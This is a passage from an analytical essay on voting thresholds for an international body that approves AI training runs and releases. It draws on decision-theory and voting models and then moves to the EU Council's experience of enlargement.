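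### When refusal only means delay

A refused developer can normally try again, so people lose a few months of a model's benefits after a wrongful refusal instead of all of them. Suppose a model will be useful for a year before a better one replaces it. The members vote when the developer first submits it and every three months after that, four times in all, and judge it afresh each time.

| Yes votes required | Average months of use lost by a safe model | Harmful models approved within four ballots |
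|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.9 | 0.17% |
| 9 of 9 | 4.1 | 0.008% |

At even odds, with resubmission allowed, unanimity beats seven of nine if the harm from a wrongful approval exceeds about 19 years of the model's benefits. If the first refusal were final, that threshold would be 131 years. Resubmission makes strict rules more attractive because a refusal forfeits less of a safe model's benefits and a harmful model gets more chances to pass. Eight of nine is still the best of the three rules when the harm equals between about four and 160 years of benefits.

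Unanimity also keeps 14% of safe models out for the whole year. The length of the delay depends on the voting interval too. If the body voted monthly and a model still had only four chances, refusals under unanimity would delay a safe model by about 1.4 months on average. A safe model that failed all four ballots would also wait out the remaining eight months of the year.

### Harm too large to add up

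Some people would assign an infinite loss to a wrongful approval that could cause human extinction. Expected loss then can't be used to choose between voting rules. Even nine independent votes let through two harmful systems in 100,000, so every threshold has an infinite expected loss, and only permanent refusal avoids it. This is true for any nonzero probability of harm.

Scher and colleagues reach a similar position without relying on infinities. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and propose halting superintelligence development until it is safe, possibly for decades. They accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They don't think these drawbacks outweigh the danger of continuing the race.

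Refusing a model does not remove the danger if outsiders could cause the same catastrophe. The expected loss is then infinite whether members approve or refuse, so they can only compare probabilities. In the four-ballot example, a harmful model is 1.7 percentage points less likely to pass under unanimity than under seven of nine, but a safe model waits 3.9 months longer. If a model is equally likely to be harmful or safe, seven of nine is the safer rule when each month without the safe model adds more than 0.43 percentage points to the chance that an outsider causes the catastrophe, whatever value anyone places on survival.

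That figure is less than half the monthly risk that the AI Futures Project would allow a single company. But it applies only if approving the safe model makes outsiders less dangerous, for example by helping defend against them. If approval instead makes them more dangerous by spurring them on, delay reduces both risks, so a higher threshold is better.

### What economic models of AI timing add

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives finite values to both sides by counting years of life for people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without it. With it, medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life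 expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

or whenever the risk is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

His figures also imply a cost ratio, which depends on what happens after a refusal. If the choice is to launch now or never, each person loses 40 years from a wrongful approval and 1,360 from a wrongful refusal. That makes the ratio 0.03, at which the nine judges should decide by simple majority.

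If a refusal instead means waiting one year, after which a safe system is certain to be available, about 2.5% of people die during the wait, assuming they have 40 years left on average. A wrongful refusal then loses about 34 years of life per person. A wrongful approval loses about 1,370, because everyone misses the long life they would have had after waiting. The ratio of the second loss to the first is now about 41, and the best threshold is seven of nine. The same assumptions about medicine and mortality can therefore support either rule, depending on whether members expect a safer system to follow.

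In Bostrom's fuller models, AI risk falls as safety research advances, and the best delay is usually zero or a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The best delay is longest when progress is moderately slow, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow. With a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, a 20% risk of catastrophe has to fall by about two percentage points a year to justify waiting.

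By his count, 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months. A six-month delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence could prevent all of them as soon as it arrived, and a vote on an ordinary model would not put that many lives at stake. For many settings, he favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That would make the vote on release more important than the vote on training.

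These conclusions depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations to later work, and counting them could make extinction a far greater loss. His simplest inequality averages over people, so it would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each, which most people would find monstrous. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

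*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), an earlier timing model, compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with other dangers to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally accept even greater risks. A member that expects most of the benefit may therefore vote yes when the others should not, even if they all agree about the danger.

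In Jones's 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner chooses how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports that growth outweighs the risk only if people's welfare rises by almost the same amount each time their income doubles, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. If each doubling adds much less welfare than the last, the loss from extinction far exceeds the gain from faster growth alone. Members who expect mainly economic gains from an AI system should therefore tolerate much less risk than members who expect medical ones.

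Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In his scenario, the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The laboratory can instead learn about safety first, then follow the full-speed research path with the smaller share of computing power it now needs. This lowers the risk to 8%, assuming safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13% of the service's value over five years, but all of its value over the first two. A member with a two-year horizon would therefore weigh the same delay very differently from one with a five-year horizon.

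The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement, and Gan's results depend on it. His model is more useful for separating the danger that builds up each month a capable model operates from the danger added by each advance to a stronger model. A pause prevents only the added danger, and only while it lasts, so refusing the next training run does nothing about a dangerous model already in use.

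Gan cites other economists who study how a society should proceed while it learns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study adopting a technology while learning about its harms, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. In both cases, what people can learn and how they learn it affect both the value of waiting and how they vote.

### Voting when waiting brings information

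Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, show that the option to wait can leave a group worse off, although it can never hurt a single decision-maker, who can still decide now. In their two-period model, members vote on an irreversible project. Each member knows whether it would benefit from the project in the first period, but learns only later whether it would benefit in the second. If the project fails the first vote, the members vote again with the new information.

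Suppose nine members consider a project that costs each of them 0.78 per period. In each period, a member has a one-half chance of benefiting, which pays it 1. A member that benefits now expects to gain 0.22 in the first period and lose 0.28 in the second, a total loss of 0.06. Under simple majority rule, waiting is worth −0.07, because the others may adopt the project later when this member doesn't benefit. The member therefore votes yes, even though it expects to lose from the project. Under a six-of-nine rule, waiting is worth −0.02, so the member votes no.

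A higher threshold makes members more willing to postpone bad projects and less willing to postpone good ones, because they fear that a good project will be blocked later if they don't approve it now. The best projects pass in the first period, so those that come back are worse on average, which is another reason for caution.

When project costs are equally likely to take any value and each member has an even chance of benefiting, simple majority is the best rule if the first vote is final. If members have the option to wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, which means six votes in a body of nine. Every stricter rule, including unanimity, then does better than simple majority.

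Messner and Polborn also let members cancel a project in the second period, with the same number of votes needed to cancel as to approve. In groups of at least 31, if cancellation is possible no more than half the time, the best threshold is between 7/11 and 3/4. Being able to cancel a project therefore does not make simple majority the best rule here, because a strict rule also makes a bad project hard to stop.

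With more than five members, even the best rule with an option to wait does worse on average than a single final vote by simple majority. An approval body could hardly use this result, since it cannot stop a developer from returning with a new AI model. The two-thirds result also applies to members who find out whether a project suits them, and who learn the same amount however they vote. If members are confident about their future interests, the best threshold in this voting model moves back towards simple majority. The voting model does not cover a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

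### When only a trial brings information

Some risks become visible only when people use a system. Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, models a group that can keep a safe option or try a risky one, and can switch back at any time. Each member finds out only through the trial whether the risky option is good for it. In the model, groups stop trials earlier than would be best for their members as a whole.

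Members have two reasons to hesitate before trying a risky new policy. If enough others discover that they benefit, they can keep it in place despite the harm to the rest, but if too few do, the doubtful majority can end it and deny those members the benefit. Requiring unanimity for the new policy removes the first danger but makes the second worse, because one doubtful member can end the trial for everyone.

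For example, suppose the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 2 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. With a discount rate of 10% a year and good news arriving once every two years on average, a person deciding alone should keep trying the risky option until the chance that it is good falls to 14%. Someone who ignored the value of learning would stop at 50%. Members of a very large group behave almost like someone who ignores that value, because none of them can expect to control what the group does with the information. In a small group, adding a member can sometimes encourage experiments by making it less likely that others will end a successful one.

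Strulovici finds that raising the threshold over time can restore the best policy. The longer a good trial runs, the more members should have benefited from it, so continuing should require more votes. An approval body could start a limited release with seven votes and require eight to extend it. But in *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a simple version of the model, simple majority did better than the theoretically optimal rule, which in that setting allowed no votes during the trial.

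In the basic model, a bad result only means missing a payment, so trials look safer than many AI releases would be. When Strulovici allows bad news to arrive as sudden losses, groups may experiment too much as well as too little. There is also little reason to run a trial if the first bad result could be a catastrophe.

### How thresholds change the length of deliberation

Members can also learn by studying evidence together before deciding. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, model a group that watches public evidence accumulate until enough members vote for one of two options. A member who is very impatient or has little at stake will accept either option almost at once. Under simple majority, one such member can cause deliberation to end early, because others may rush to vote for their preferred option before that member helps the other side win.

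A supermajority prevents this unless several members are impatient. A single very patient member can hold up the decision indefinitely only under unanimity. A threshold of seven votes out of nine would therefore protect a body against one or two members of each kind. Haste is somewhat less dangerous in an approval body than in this model, where either option needs *k* votes. Opponents of a risky step don't need to hurry, because the step stays blocked while the evidence comes in, but its supporters may still rush to approve it before the evidence turns against it.

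In a later version, *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues (2018) find that stricter rules, more patient members and more varied preferences all lengthen deliberation and make decisions more accurate. They also find that balanced committees would unanimously prefer to let a moderate chair decide when to stop deliberating rather than require unanimity.

A laboratory experiment by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues supports the concern about haste. Groups under majority rule made especially quick and inaccurate decisions, while gathering information step by step helped most under unanimous rules. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) found that discussion made groups more efficient under simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, and narrowed the differences between the rules.

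These models support extra votes when the members can learn more, but they give no reason to wait for evidence which a developer has no duty to produce after being refused approval.

### Five decisions and their thresholds

Delaying a decision can make a release safer, but it can also make an emergency worse. Suppose a model is already running and the nine judges vote on whether to halt it. If three votes are enough, they halt 99.6% of harmful models and 5.3% of safe ones on the first ballot. These are the same error rates as when approval requires seven of nine votes. If one vote is enough, they halt 61% of safe models, so letting any single member halt a model would require strict limits.

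A false alarm does less harm if the halt ends automatically after a short time. The body could allow three members to stop a model for two weeks while the others examine the evidence. Extending the halt could then require five votes.

Wrongly refusing a safety fix is usually more dangerous than wrongly approving one. Suppose nine out of ten fixes are sound and a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval. The best threshold for the nine judges is then five votes. If the developer can undo a faulty fix quickly, applying the fix first and voting afterwards would be better still. A rule that requires seven votes for every change to an approved model would leave known flaws unfixed while members negotiated.

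Raising a general limit, such as the amount of computing power that developers may use without approval, affects many systems at once. If the body can still grant individual exemptions, refusing to raise the limit does little harm, so a high threshold is reasonable. Publishing a model's weights also needs a high threshold because nobody can reverse it. A charter could require two successful votes some weeks apart, which would guard against a hasty decision but add delay.

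The thresholds below are starting points for a body of nine members with the error rates used here. They would change with the members' accuracy and with how much harm from delay and wrongful approval the members accept.

| Decision | Main cost of a wrongful yes | Main cost of delay | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | A dangerous system exists and may escape before release; members can stop the run if they notice in time | Lost ground if a major rival is outside the body | 7 of 9, with further votes at set stages |
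| Release a model | Harm until withdrawal, or permanent exposure if the developer publishes the weights | Lost benefits; test results that go out of date | 7 of 9 for a model the developer can withdraw, 8 of 9 for published weights |
| Raise a general limit | Many harmful systems may go ahead without a vote | Small if individual exemptions are available | 8 of 9, with an expiry date |
| Order an emergency halt | Interrupted service, usually for a short time | Harm continues and may spread | 3 of 9 for a short halt, 5 of 9 to extend it |
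| Apply a safety fix | New faults, which the developer can often undo | A known flaw stays open | 5 of 9, or a vote after the fix |

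## Compliance, exit and the admission of new members

All the thresholds above assume that members accept the result when they lose a vote. Nobody can force a powerful state to obey the way a government can force a company on its territory, so such a state will comply only while staying in the approval body is worth more to it than breaking the rules.

### When an outvoted member complies

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a group that votes repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. A halt to one kind of training run would be an example. A successful action brings each member a benefit *B*. Taking part costs supporters θ<sub>L</sub>, which is less than *B*, and opponents θ<sub>H</sub>, which is more. Before each issue comes up, nobody knows which side they will be on. If any member breaks a decision, cooperation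 ends for good, so an outvoted member complies when

$$\theta_H-B\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U(q)$$

The left side is what the member saves now by refusing to take part. The right side is what it expects to gain from all later votes. *U*(*q*) is the average gain per vote when *q* members must agree, and δ is the value of the next vote as a share of this one's.

Suppose a supporter gains 1 unit from each action, an opponent loses 1.5, and nine members are each equally likely to be either. If members always complied, the best threshold would be six of nine.

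| Yes votes required | Average gain per member per vote | Lowest δ at which outvoted members comply |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 0.073 | 95.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.046 | 97.0% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.015 | 99.0% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.002 | Any |

Raising the threshold from six to eight makes compliance harder to sustain. An outvoted member still loses 1.5 by complying, but it expects to gain less from future decisions because fewer useful actions pass. Only unanimity removes the temptation to defy a decision, since no member ever has to act against its wishes. The choice is therefore between six of nine and unanimity. If δ is below 95.3%, the members have to settle for unanimity, although it gives them less than a thirtieth of what six of nine would. This is why Maggi and Morelli find unanimity best over a wide range of cases.

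Patience here depends partly on how long governments expect to stay in power and how often they vote. If members value a gain next year at 80% of the same gain today, δ is 80% with yearly votes, 94.6% with quarterly votes and 98.2% with monthly votes. Of these, only monthly voting could sustain a six-of-nine threshold. A developer that expects its next model to decide the race has almost no reason to value later votes, however often the members meet.

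Growth can make compliance harder. With the same gains and losses, the best enforceable threshold is two of three members or 17 of 27, and the lowest δ needed to enforce it rises from 88.9% with three members to 98.8% with 27. If each member supports three quarters of proposals, the lowest δ rises only from 75% to 80%. Maggi and Morelli are more optimistic because the members in their model choose whom to admit and turn away candidates that would make the group less valuable. Such a group may start with unanimity and later switch to majority voting, but it never moves from majority voting to unanimity. It also stays smaller while it uses unanimity, because each new member can also block an action.

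Several other conditions make members more likely to comply with majority decisions. Members that usually want the same things gain more from staying together, so similarity favours majority rule. Payments to outvoted members also help, unless members care so little about the future that they would refuse to pay. Where stakes vary, it may be best to require unanimity for the most sensitive issues and a majority for technical ones, because the temptation to defect grows with the stakes.

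### Why an approval body is different

Maggi and Morelli's model fits a vote to halt development that would otherwise continue. In that case a unanimity rule is self-enforcing, because a developer with a veto can block any halt it opposes.

An approval body refuses by default, so under unanimity a single no vote obliges the developer to hold back. Unanimity therefore requires more compliance from developers than any other voting threshold.

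For example, suppose a developer submits one safe model per round, worth 1 unit to it if released. Membership also brings a benefit each round, such as access to chips or to other members' markets. The developer could leave, release everything and give up that benefit. If *a* is the chance that the members approve its model, it accepts a refusal only if the benefit per round is at least

$$(1-a)+\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

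With δ at 95% and the nine judges from the first section, membership has to be worth 11% of a model per round under a seven-of-nine rule, 28% under eight of nine and 67% under unanimity. Under unanimity with 38 members, it has to be worth slightly more than a whole model. If founders choose unanimity for its caution, a leading developer may end up outside the body, and the founders would have no say over what that developer releases.

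### Cooperation over many votes

Members can also accept losses because they expect others to do the same for them later. Macé and Treibich (2023), in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, give an example with three members and two kinds of proposal. One kind gives the members 5, 1 and −3 units, and the other gives them 5, −1 and −1, with each member equally likely to receive any of the three payoffs. Both kinds average 1 unit per member, so the group does best by passing every proposal.

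In a single vote, only the first kind of proposal passes under simple majority, and neither kind passes under unanimity. If the members vote repeatedly, they can support proposals that hurt them in return for the same support later, and go back to voting selfishly if this cooperation fails. Suppose 80% of proposals are of the first kind. Members can then keep approving every proposal under unanimity if δ is at least 75%, but under simple majority it must be at least 83%. Between those values, each member averages 1 unit per vote under unanimity and only 0.8 under simple majority.

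Unanimity does better because members lose more when cooperation breaks down. If members vote selfishly, unanimity passes nothing, while simple majority still passes 80% of proposals and so gives them less reason to make sacrifices. More generally, Macé and Treibich find that simple majority is best for impatient members and that a supermajority can be best at intermediate patience. Unanimity can be the single best rule if members' interests do not differ too much. *Repeated Majority Voting* (2024), a later version of their paper, presents the model as a rationale for supermajorities.

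Macé and Treibich assume that someone enforces each decision. Impatient members should therefore use simple majority if they can enforce the results and, in Maggi and Morelli's setting, unanimity if they cannot. The repeated-voting model also assumes that everyone can see how much each proposal helps or hurts the others, so a government that exaggerates its objections could make cooperation difficult. The advantage of unanimity also depends on members expecting cooperation, because if they expect selfish votes, cooperation breaks down from the start.

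### What a leading state gains by breaking away

A state that is ahead in AI may value its chances alone more than any future votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate when one of two rival states would break an agreement to limit AI development. They value the present balance of power at 1 and winning the race at *W*. The first state to defect wins with probability *w*, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, which has probability *d*. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero, so the agreement holds if

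$$W(1-d)\,w<1$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could hold if winning is worth at most 1.5, the first defector has at most a 75% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. At those values the left side is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, so defection is slightly advantageous. Their appendix gives the correct limit for *w*, about 74%. It also mistakenly states that defection is never advantageous if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*W*, which is 67% when *W* is 1.5. The condition implies a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*, or 33%.

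A bigger problem is that the estimate treats defeat by a rival as no better than the destruction of both sides. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If losing is worth *L* and catastrophe *K*, the expected value of defecting becomes

$$(1-d)\bigl[wW+(1-w)L\bigr]+dK$$

The table keeps their other figures and varies these two values. The last column gives the risk of catastrophe above which the state should comply.

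| Value of losing | Value of catastrophe | Value of defecting (complying = 1) | Risk above which complying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.13 | 20% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.91 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.03 | 11% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.63 | 4% |

A state that finds defeat tolerable is more willing to gamble, and one that considers catastrophe much worse than defeat is less willing. The original estimate is so close to the break-even point that a small change in the value placed on either outcome reverses the result. The estimate cannot show whether a real agreement would hold, but it does show what the parties would have to believe for it to hold.

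Complying is worth less than 1 to a state that has just lost a vote. In the third row, such a state would stay only if it lost less than about 9% of the value it places on the present balance from the refusal. A leader also has a better chance of winning alone. If the other values in that row stay the same, a leader with an 80% chance should comply, because defecting is worth 0.98, but one with a 90% chance should not, because defecting is worth 1.12.

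Suspicion can lead a state to break an agreement that both sides would rather keep. Suppose the first defector has only a 65% chance of winning, the two sides have equal chances if both defect at once, and losing and catastrophe again count as zero. Complying is worth 1 if the rival complies and 0.47 if it defects. Defecting is worth 0.88 if the rival complies and 0.68 if it defects. With these values, a state should defect if it believes there is more than a 38% chance that its rival will.

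Fast detection helps because the other side can respond before the defector builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on restrictions built into AI chips. A state that secretly bypassed such restrictions could gain a lead while they still limited its rivals' chips.

Maggi and Morelli suggest that a group may have to give vetoes to powerful members, because it cannot punish them as severely as weaker ones. They offer this as an intuition and do not model it. In an approval body, a veto would let a leading state block other members' models but not secure approval for its own, which is what it most wants. Access to shared test results or a lower threshold would do more to keep it in the body.

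The other members can also threaten to leave. In *Club-in-the-club*, Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues study groups in which the least productive member can use its veto to hold everyone to its preferred level of effort. The others can push it to do more by threatening to form an inner group without it. Eight members of an approval body could likewise threaten to leave a ninth that refuses everything, but the threat is weak if the ninth is the leading developer, because the eight would then be competing with it as an outsider.

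### How the threshold affects preparation

States decide how much to invest in testing laboratories, secure data centres and trained inspectors before they know which joint projects will come up. *Organizing Cooperation* (Harstad, 2003) models this choice. In the model, the members of a club first set a majority rule. Each member then decides how much to invest in making a future project more valuable to itself. Finally, a majority coalition forms and proposes whether to go ahead with the project and who should pay whom.

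If the threshold is high, the members that benefit most have to compensate most of those that lose. A member that prepares well therefore has to share its gains, so members invest too little in preparation. In a simple case where all members must agree and they split the total gain equally, a member that raises its own gain by 27 units keeps 9 in a club of three, 3 in a club of nine and 1 in a club of 27.

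If the threshold is low, the winning coalition has fewer losers to compensate and can make a large minority pay. The coalition consists of the members most in favour of the project, so each member invests too much to be one of them. The best threshold balances the two effects.

In the published version, *Majority Rules and Incentives* (2005), Harstad concludes that the best threshold rises with the value of the project and the club's ability to enforce decisions, and falls as members' preferences become more varied. Because he defines the threshold as a fraction of a large membership, growth affects it mainly through the kind of members who join. If newcomers make the club's preferences more varied, the fraction should fall. If newcomers differ in size or starting conditions, their votes should have different weights.

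The threshold should also be lower if a member's preparations benefit others, for example if one state's testing laboratory could discover dangers that threaten every member. But Harstad's mechanism requires side payments, so it applies better to sharing the costs and benefits of a common testing programme than to a dispute over whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

In Harstad's model, the founders have a reason to lower the threshold when members' preferences are more varied. Maggi and Morelli's model suggests that this variety also makes outvoted members more likely to break away.

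### Which rules survive a vote to change them

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules members would keep if they could vote to change the rules. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under the rule itself. A constitution can set one threshold, *s*, for ordinary decisions and another, *S*, for changing *s*. Such a constitution is self-stable if there is no other threshold that *S* or more members prefer to *s*.

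They consider it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for amendments, because in many groups no such rule is self-stable. Separate thresholds can help, but even a group that makes ordinary decisions by simple majority and amendments by two thirds may want to change its rule.

It is a clear mistake to set a lower threshold for amending the voting rules than for ordinary decisions. Until 2000, California required two thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and that year 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. If an approval body required seven of nine votes to release a model but only five to amend its rules, five members could lower the release threshold to five and then approve the model themselves.

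Starting with unanimity creates the opposite problem. In Barbera and Jackson's model, each member has a known probability of favouring future proposals and wants to get its way as often as possible. Suppose eight of nine members have an even chance of favouring each proposal, and the ninth has a 10% chance. By their formulas, the eight would prefer a threshold of five and the ninth would prefer unanimity. The ninth can block a lower threshold indefinitely if the charter also requires unanimity for amendments, but not if amendments need only eight votes.

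As the body grows, it is more likely to include a member who objects to giving up unanimity. If each member independently has a 10% chance of preferring unanimity to any other rule, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three members, 61% with nine and 94% with 27. In Maggi and Morelli's model, members can move from unanimity to majority voting without this difficulty because they all have the same expectations about the future. Real members might have to compensate the objector for its consent. Founders who expect to need a lower threshold should therefore agree on it before they admit anyone else.

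### Growing from three members to nine to 27

Suppose three founders begin with unanimity and expect membership to grow to nine and then 27. Their charter could fix the number of yes votes required at three, or it could fix the fraction required, such as two thirds or all of the members. It could also set a different threshold for each membership size.

One possible schedule requires 64% of the members plus one vote, rounded up to a whole number. Approval then takes three votes of three, seven of nine or 19 of 27. For the judges in the first section, this is the best rule at these sizes if safe and harmful systems are equally common and a wrongful approval is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The table shows the share of safe and harmful systems that pass under each option.

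| Rule in the charter | 3 members | 9 members | 27 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes votes | 73% safe, 2.7% harmful | Almost all safe, 54% harmful | Almost all safe, 99.5% harmful |
| All members | 73% safe, 2.7% harmful | 39% safe, 0.002% harmful | 6% safe, almost no harmful |
| Two thirds | 97% safe, 22% harmful | 99% safe, 2.5% harmful | 99.98% safe, 0.009% harmful |
| Schedule | 73% safe, 2.7% harmful | 95% safe, 0.4% harmful | 99.9% safe, 0.002% harmful |

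Requiring a fixed number of votes, such as three, becomes dangerous as the body grows because any three members can then approve almost anything. A two-thirds threshold is too lax with three members, and unanimity is too strict with 27. The schedule requires unanimity with up to five members, then lowers the required share as membership grows, to five votes of six, nine of 12 and 13 of 18.

The schedule also makes it easier to keep developers in the body. By the earlier formula, the benefit of membership under the schedule has to be worth 32% of a model per round with three members, 11% with nine and 5% with 27. Under unanimity, it has to be worth the same 32% with three members, but 67% with nine and 99% with 27.

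These figures depend on the assumption that newcomers judge systems independently and as well as the founders do. If eight of the 27 members voted against every system, the body would approve only 14% of safe systems under the schedule, compared with 42% under a two-thirds threshold. If newcomers copied the founders' test results, the schedule would lower the required share of votes even though the newcomers had added no evidence. The founders could base each step in the schedule on the number of members that run their own tests, and leave the threshold unchanged when a newcomer doesn't run its own.

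A schedule also gives members a reason to admit allies to win votes. If five of nine members support a model, they are two votes short. They could admit five like-minded states and win with ten votes of 14. Under a two-thirds rule, they could admit three and win with eight votes of 12. Admitting a member should therefore require at least as many votes as approving a model. The charter could also make new members wait before they vote on systems already under review.

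The schedule also has to lower the threshold when members leave. If the charter always required seven votes, a nine-member body that lost three members could approve nothing. With the schedule, the remaining six would need five votes. This keeps the body able to approve proposals, but members could also walk out to lower the number of votes needed. The new threshold should therefore apply only to proposals submitted after the departure.

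Finally, the founders could require unanimity to amend the schedule. A single member could then prevent the others from abandoning it, but could not stop the threshold from changing as the body grew. But if the founders had set the wrong thresholds, these would be very hard to correct. Requiring all but one member to vote for an amendment would make mistakes easier to correct, and at nine members or more it would still be a higher threshold than the schedule sets for approving a model.

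## What happened when voting bodies grew

The European Union (EU) has the fullest record of how a growing body votes. Its governments have passed laws under written thresholds since it had six members, and it now has 27. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and ministers from the member states vote on them in the Council of the European Union. Some subjects, such as taxation and foreign policy, require unanimity. Most others require a qualified majority, a supermajority in which larger countries count for more.

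### The forecast of gridlock

Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Before these enlargements, Baldwin and Widgren (2003) warned in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma* that the enlarged Council faced paralysis under the Treaty of Nice's voting rules. A proposal had to meet three thresholds to pass, based on its share of weighted votes, the number of member states in favour and the share of the EU's population they represented.

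Baldwin and Widgren had a computer list every possible combination of yes and no votes, about 134 million for 27 members, and calculate the share that would pass. This share, which they call the passage probability, is the chance that a proposal passes if every government decides by tossing a coin.

| Members | Voting rules | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | In force at the time | 21.9% |
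| 9 | In force at the time | 14.7% |
| 10 | In force at the time | 13.7% |
| 12 | In force at the time | 9.8% |
| 15 | In force at the time | 7.8% |
| 27 | Old rules extended to the newcomers | 2.5% |
| 27 | Treaty of Nice | 2.1% |

By this measure, the reform that governments designed for a larger Council made it slightly less able to act than no reform at all.

Small changes in the threshold have large effects. With 27 members, a rule that requires half the states and half the population has a passage probability of 35.8%. Raising both requirements to 60% cuts that probability to 8.5%, and raising them to 70% cuts it to 1.6%. The required share of states matters more than the required share of population, because six countries held about three quarters of the population, so a few large countries voting yes can supply much of the population share needed.

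With both thresholds at 60%, the probability of a proposal passing falls from 13.1% to 8.5% when membership grows from 25 to 27. Part of that fall is due to rounding, because 60% of 25 is exactly 15 states, while 60% of 27 is 16.2, which rounds up to 17.

Baldwin and Widgren admit that their exact figures mean little, because the Commission does not propose laws at random. But the downward trend also depends on assuming random proposals. Suppose each state has one vote, states vote independently, and a proposal needs 11 of 15 votes before enlargement and 20 of 27 after, which is close to the required share of weighted votes. If each government has a 50% chance of accepting a proposal, growth cuts the chance of passing from 5.9% to 1.0%. If each has a 90% chance, growth raises it from 98.7% to 99.6%. If the original 15 accept 90% of proposals and the 12 newcomers only 60%, the chance of passing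 falls from 98.7% to 73%, a substantial drop that still lets most proposals pass.

There is also reason to doubt the table's forecast. The Council kept legislating as membership grew from six to 15, even though the passage probability fell by almost two thirds. The EU has also repeatedly adopted sanctions on Russia by unanimity since 2022, although 27 governments voting by coin toss would all agree only about once in 134 million attempts. Before one round passed, Hungary secured an exemption for pipeline oil.

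### What the speed studies found

Researchers usually measure the Council's speed by the time between a Commission proposal and a Council decision. Schulz and König (2000) used this measure to test the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's claim that majority voting might make little difference in practice.

Most of the evidence on this point is against Scharpf. König and Schulz (1997) found that qualified majority voting shortened the wait for a decision and that involving the European Parliament lengthened it. These two rules had by far the largest effects of any factors they tested. König and Bräuninger (1998) found that the Council also adopted a higher share of proposals under majority voting than under unanimity. Häge (2012) reviewed the field and noted that the studies agreed on the effect of majority voting even though they used different samples and statistical models.

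Law-making could slow overall even as voting rules loosened. König (2007) examined almost 9,500 proposals from 1984 to 1999, when governments extended majority voting to more subjects, and found that the process slowed significantly. Majority voting still sped up decisions, but the Parliament's growing role added a modest delay.

The usual history of the Council may also overstate the effect of written rules. In 1966, governments informally agreed to the Luxembourg Compromise, which let a country hold up a majority vote when it claimed a very important national interest. Many accounts say that this paralysed the Council until treaty reforms in 1987 and 1992. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) uses data from 1974 to 1995 to show that decision-making in the 1970s was "anything but paralyzed" and that scholars had greatly overstated the compromise's effect. *Informal procedures, institutional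 change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) points out that governments had also informally renounced the compromise at a Paris summit in 1974. The threshold that members observe can therefore change more than once without any change to the written rules.

The studies found different effects of growth itself. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, found that a larger membership slowed law-making, as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. They analysed all directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a pending proposal passes at any given moment, and allowed the factors to change while a proposal was pending.

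In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007), Golub found the opposite for the most important types of law. He reported that majority voting and enlargement had both sped up decision-making throughout the EU's history, while extreme differences between governments' preferences had slowed it. He also argued that four earlier studies using similar methods were too flawed for their conclusions to be reliable.

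Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, contrasts a set of 5,183 proposals of all kinds with Golub's 1,141 directives, which are laws that set goals but let national governments choose how to meet them. The larger set contains many routine measures, which growth might slow without affecting major laws. Golub's data also end before the 2004 enlargement, and Hertz and Leuffen's include only two years after it, so neither study provides much evidence of how a Council of 25 or more members adjusted over time.

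### What happened after 2004

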